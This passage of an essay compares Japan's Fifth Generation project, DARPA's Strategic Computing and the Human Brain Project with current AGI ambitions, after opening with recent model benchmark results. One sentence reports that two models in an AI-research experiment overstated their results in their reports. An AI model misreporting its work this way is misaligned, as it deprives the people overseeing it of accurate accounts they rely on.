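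That is a huge improvement in 13 months, and the projects are too varied for a single trick to explain it. But the same announcement gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 two months earlier. Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games but did about twice as well at paid work. A client who treated the game scores as a measure of general ability would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for that work.

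The index covers work that a freelancer can deliver as files. It leaves out physical work and projects that need regular conversation with the client, so a nurse's or site manager's job would not qualify. It also measures a model's skill but not how the model acquired it, so Chollet could object that a company might raise its model's score by training on similar projects.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with new ideas, an ability that is harder to train for. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

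One invention is a small sample, and both models were a generation old when the results came out. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the problem. Those models had already been exposed to the human method, so nobody can tell how much of their improvement came from invention and how much from recall.

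## What became of earlier national programmes with similar aims

In 1982, fifteen years before the term AGI appeared, Japan's government set out to build computers that could reason. The United States followed a year later with a programme for "machine intelligence", and in 2013 the European Union backed a project to simulate the human brain. Each programme ran for about ten years, and none achieved its most ambitious aim in that time.

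| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Japan, 1982–1992 | United States, 1983–1993 | European Union, 2013–2023 |
| Aim | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Machine intelligence, with military uses | A simulation of the human brain |
| Money | 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) | $1 billion | €607 million, including €406 million from the EU |
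| Approach | Logic programming on parallel computers | New chips, parallel computers and AI software, combined in three military systems | Brain data and supercomputer models |
| A measurable target | 100 million logical inferences per second | A driverless vehicle crossing country at up to 60 km/h | The whole brain, cell by cell, within a decade |
| Result | Met | 20 km/h, on a road | Not met |

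### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project belonged to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. A new institute, ICOT, ran it with staff from the country's computer manufacturers. Its workforce was around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

*Aim of the Project*, ICOT's summary of the project, gives the central idea as "logical inference using knowledgebases". In logic programming, a person writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in ordinary programming the person tells the computer what to do at each step. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent.

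ICOT measured the speed of its machines in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. A typical workstation of the early 1980s performed about 100,000 per second. The project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion by having many processors work on different parts of a problem at once. ICOT first built a machine that made one inference at a time. According to its paper *Research and development*, it then used that experience to design a "parallel inference machine" and a language for programming it.

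The hardware worked. In June 1992 the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel reported that the project had reached 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of its target range. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he also found that some programs ran almost twice as fast on twice as many processors, which is hard to achieve. He was amazed by how much parallel software the engineers had written in about two and a half years.

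Reasoning machines did not follow, partly because the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are ten possible arguments of one step, 100 of two steps and 1,000 of three. A computer that tries them all and becomes 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Programmers can do better by finding ways to ignore unpromising rules, but a target for inferences per second does not help them find those ways.

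People also had to supply the knowledge. One of ICOT's programs reasoned about legal cases. Such a program can apply the rule that a careless driver must pay for the damage, but someone has to specify what counts as careless. Drivers can be careless in endless ways, and running the program on a faster machine doesn't add rules for the ones it lacks.

ICOT also tested applications late. Bibel mentioned critics of this delay and replied that the institute had to finish the machines and basic software first. That was true of the parallel machines, but the engineers could have tested more of the reasoning on ordinary computers. Bibel was less sure that ICOT had needed special-purpose hardware, a question he considered still open in 1992. Buyers soon settled it by choosing ordinary computers, which kept getting faster and could do everything else as well.

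Bibel judged the project very favourably overall and called its decision to rely only on logic "a real bargain". He specialised in automated reasoning and had dealings with the project's researchers, so he was well placed to judge the science but unlikely to doubt its premise.

### How Japan's aims helped to sell an American programme

The best account of the American programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). The military research agency DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew funding before the historians had finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, but they interviewed many of the people involved and found documents in former employees' attics and garages.

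Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed the programme in September 1982. He justified the budget by pointing to Japan, which he said planned to outspend the United States five to one on general AI technology. The following year the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to dominate AI. Feigenbaum, whose research DARPA had long funded, repeated the warning to Congress. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and wanted to give the programme "substantially" more than the $50 million DARPA had requested for its first year.

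Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and on the wrong technical path. Cooper thought their main interest was machine translation. He still presented Japan as a threat, and later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He said he had made the trip to collect material for this argument.

Some of the alarm was sincere. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, and some leading computer scientists expected the same to happen in AI. The American response cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project. A draft plan from May 1983 included the same target of 100 million inferences per second, to be reached by 1990. Its subtitle used the phrase "Super Intelligent Computers", 43 years before the White House adopted almost the same phrase.

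This history is a reason to be cautious about American accounts of Chinese AI. Cooper was better informed than most of Congress, but Congress heard the more frightening version. An official who describes a foreign programme as a race to AGI may believe it, but may also be arguing for funding at home.

### What the Strategic Computing Initiative promised and delivered

Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make possible faster parallel computers, which would run better AI software to support military systems. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the history, notes that DARPA chose three applications, each to appeal to a different armed service.

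| Application | Intended user | The plan in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Travel 50 km across country, inspect a target and report back | DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help with everything from navigation to battle tactics | Useful components, but no complete assistant |
| Battle management | Navy | Assess enemy forces, propose strikes and simulate the outcomes | Two planning systems in regular use by the late 1980s |

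The plan depended on inventions that did not exist yet. Expert systems, the leading AI software of the time, had about 2,000 hand-written rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA expected the vehicle to need 6,500 rules applied at 7,000 per second, and a vision system that ran hundreds of times faster than existing computers allowed. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to start work at the same time as the researchers who were supposed to supply these parts.

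In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for just over a kilometre in under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. It weighed eight tons and had a single large "eye" at the front. Engineers soon found that its vision system could not reliably interpret the road when there were shadows, repairs, dirt tracked onto the tarmac or low autumn sun reflecting off polished pebbles. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, its successor handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the on-board computers.

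Public demonstrations made matters worse by distorting the research. Martin Marietta could not risk a failure in front of the press, so it avoided experimental software. By November 1987 the vehicle could reach 20 km/h and steer around plastic dustbins. A review panel visited around that time, and one of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the project as "too much demo-driven". The army had never shown much interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

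Kanade's colleagues had meanwhile used programme money to build their own vehicle, a converted van called Navlab, which they first tested at ten centimetres per second. They could fail in private, and they kept working after DARPA abandoned the larger vehicle. A successor to Navlab reached 100 km/h on a motorway in the 1990s with the help of neural networks, which the Strategic Computing managers had largely dismissed.

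The programme did best where researchers had a well-defined task. In speech recognition, DARPA gave every team the same recordings once a year and compared their error rates. By late 1989, Sphinx could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, almost as fast as the person spoke. Another system, added late in the programme, reduced the time needed to plan the transport of troops and equipment from days or weeks to hours. The army used it to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990, and some people say this alone justified everything the programme spent on AI.

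Nobody produced the general reasoning software that was supposed to serve all the applications. By the late 1980s DARPA had quietly changed the goal from machine intelligence to computers that could perform a trillion operations per second, which it eventually got. A single Nvidia H100 chip is now about a thousand times faster.

Roland and Shiman blame the failure on trying to schedule inventions. Apollo's planners could map a route to the Moon because the necessary parts existed or were within reach, whereas Strategic Computing had to connect components that nobody had invented. They still think Strategic Computing spent its money at least as well as most government research programmes. *ARPA and SCI*, a later review of their book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. Navlab's history supports this explanation, since the vehicle improved as researchers gained better methods and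 smaller, faster computers.

### An aim with several meanings

The two founders of Strategic Computing disagreed about its purpose. Kahn wanted to fund good research in chips, computers and AI, and believed uses would emerge in ways nobody could predict. Cooper, who had to persuade Congress, wanted military products with delivery dates. The final plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable.

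Outside the programme, some computer scientists feared it was meant to build killer robots, and others suspected it was a front for President Reagan's missile defence scheme. Members of Congress saw it as a response to Japan. One participant said in 1985 that the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

Roland and Shiman had years of interviews and internal documents, but could not find a single answer to what the drafters of Strategic Computing meant. They conclude that the vagueness helped, because each group could support the programme it thought it was getting. The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 may work in the same way. If so, there may be no single answer to what its drafters meant either.

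### The Human Brain Project

In 2013, the European Commission chose neuroscientist Henry Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagships", large research programmes meant to last a decade. Markram, who had mocked IBM's "cat brain", promised that the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of individual cells within that time. He also argued that this would lead to better treatments for mental disorders, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*.

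Many neuroscientists thought this was far-fetched from the start. The dispute escalated in 2014, when Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the project's work on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. A network of 18 laboratories left as a result. More than 150 scientists then signed an open letter to the Commission that criticised the project's management and asked the Commission to reconsider its purpose before the next round of funding.

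The EU appointed independent specialists, who recommended setting clearer goals and bringing back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger body. Markram's explanation, in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, was that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

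Under its new leaders the project concentrated on shared tools and data, which had been among its original aims. Researchers combined three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions into an atlas, and found six regions that nobody had described before. They mapped part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, in a model with about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in a human brain. Others developed neuromorphic computers. A trial in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether a computer model of a patient's brain could help surgeons find the source of the seizures.

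Most of this work is now available through EBRAINS, an online collection of data, software and computing services for brain researchers. In March 2023, six months before the project ended, the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the call in June.

Assessments differ according to which aim the assessor considers. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Commission, describes the objective as building digital infrastructure for neuroscience and judges the results "impressive". It reports that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS. Markram's proposal had become famous for promising a simulated brain, which the review's summary does not mention.

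The neuroscientists whom Scientific American interviewed were less satisfied. Yves Frégnac, who took part in the project, said "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, would have expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. Timothy O'Leary, who was not involved in the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

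Early supporters of the Human Brain Project spoke of €1 billion, but it received €607 million. Pipa and colleagues describe this as EU funding, but according to the project's own brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, it includes contributions from partners. The EU's share was about two-fifths of the €1 billion, so the headline budget was a poor guide to what the EU would spend.

### What lasted, and what it cost

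Defenders of all three programmes point to what they left behind. Japan had engineers with rare experience of parallel computing. American universities had better equipment and MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips designed by students and researchers. European neuroscientists had a brain atlas and a habit of sharing data. These benefits are real, and may be most of what a sensible official hopes for when approving an ambitious aim.

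But almost any large research budget trains people and produces tools. To justify the aim, its defenders would have to show that it attracted money that would otherwise have gone somewhere less useful, or that it led researchers to do better work than they would have chosen to do. O'Leary's remark supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is mixed, because the atlas did not require a promise to simulate the brain, and 18 laboratories left because of that promise.

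An ambitious goal can also draw talented people into the wrong work. In 1984 Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's best-known mainframes, reviewed the American programme for the Pentagon. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended powerful small computers instead. Companies were already improving these, and they soon outsold the specialised machines that Japan and DARPA had backed.

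The computer scientist Jonathan Bowen similarly notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (Bowen) that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, which had paid for much of the early research behind the internet, on which the web runs. Still, the programme's managers left out networking for most of the programme, although Kahn had made his name in that field.

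All three programmes got further with specific targets than with general ones. ICOT reached its target for inference speed, the Americans reached their goals for speech, and the Europeans exceeded their targets for use of EBRAINS. This is partly because people set numerical targets for things they already know how to pursue. A programme can also meet a target without getting any closer to its larger aim, as ICOT found, so an observer needs to know why the target matters as well as whether the programme reached it.

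The programmes' stated aims were a better guide to their spending than to their results. ICOT spent ten years on logic machines, as it had said it would, which is good evidence that it meant what it said. DARPA changed course within about five years because the technology did not work, and the Human Brain Project did so in about the same time because its own scientists rebelled. By the halfway point, the founding documents of these two programmes were no longer a reliable guide to their work.

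### How far the comparison with AGI holds

None of the three programmes used the term AGI, and each resembles a different part of what governments are doing now. Strategic Computing came closest to AGI in the full sense, since its managers hoped for machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. ICOT set out to build a new kind of computer for handling knowledge in many fields, which is nearer to general-purpose AI. The Human Brain Project is the obvious precedent for the "brain-inspired general intelligence system" in China's five-year plan.

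Like ICOT, Song-Chun Zhu's institute in Beijing is state-backed and committed itself to one theory of intelligence while most of the industry went another way. ICOT's fate suggests that Zhu should test his approach on useful problems early, though it does not show that he is wrong. China as a whole is less exposed than Japan was, because the plan encourages several approaches and Chinese companies are building large language models regardless.

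The greatest difference is the technology. In the 1980s no AI system had broad abilities, and an expert system that diagnosed infections could do nothing else. Today one model can write software, translate a contract and explain a proof. The best agent completes about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. Customers already pay for these abilities, so the research no longer depends on one agency's willingness to keep funding it.

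Faster hardware also brings more than it did for ICOT, because language models improve with more computation in a way that hand-written rules could not. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule, 1,000 times as much computation cuts a language model's error by about 30%. Such improvements have brought new abilities, even though a 30% cut may not sound like much more than three extra steps of reasoning.

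Some of the programmes' aims have since been achieved. Phones transcribe speech, software translates between Japanese and English, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers. These technologies arrived decades late and relied mainly on neural networks, which ICOT's logic-based approach left out and DARPA's managers underrated. A forecaster in 1990 who concluded from the failures that machines would never do these things would have been as wrong as one who believed the original timetables.

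Three disappointments are also a small sample, and people remember them partly because they disappointed. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and China's "two bombs, one satellite" all achieved what their governments set out to do. According to Roland and Shiman, programmes like Apollo succeed because engineers already know roughly what to build. Researchers disagree about whether engineers now know this about AGI. If AGI still requires an idea that nobody has had, a national programme can pay many people to look for that idea but cannot schedule its discovery.
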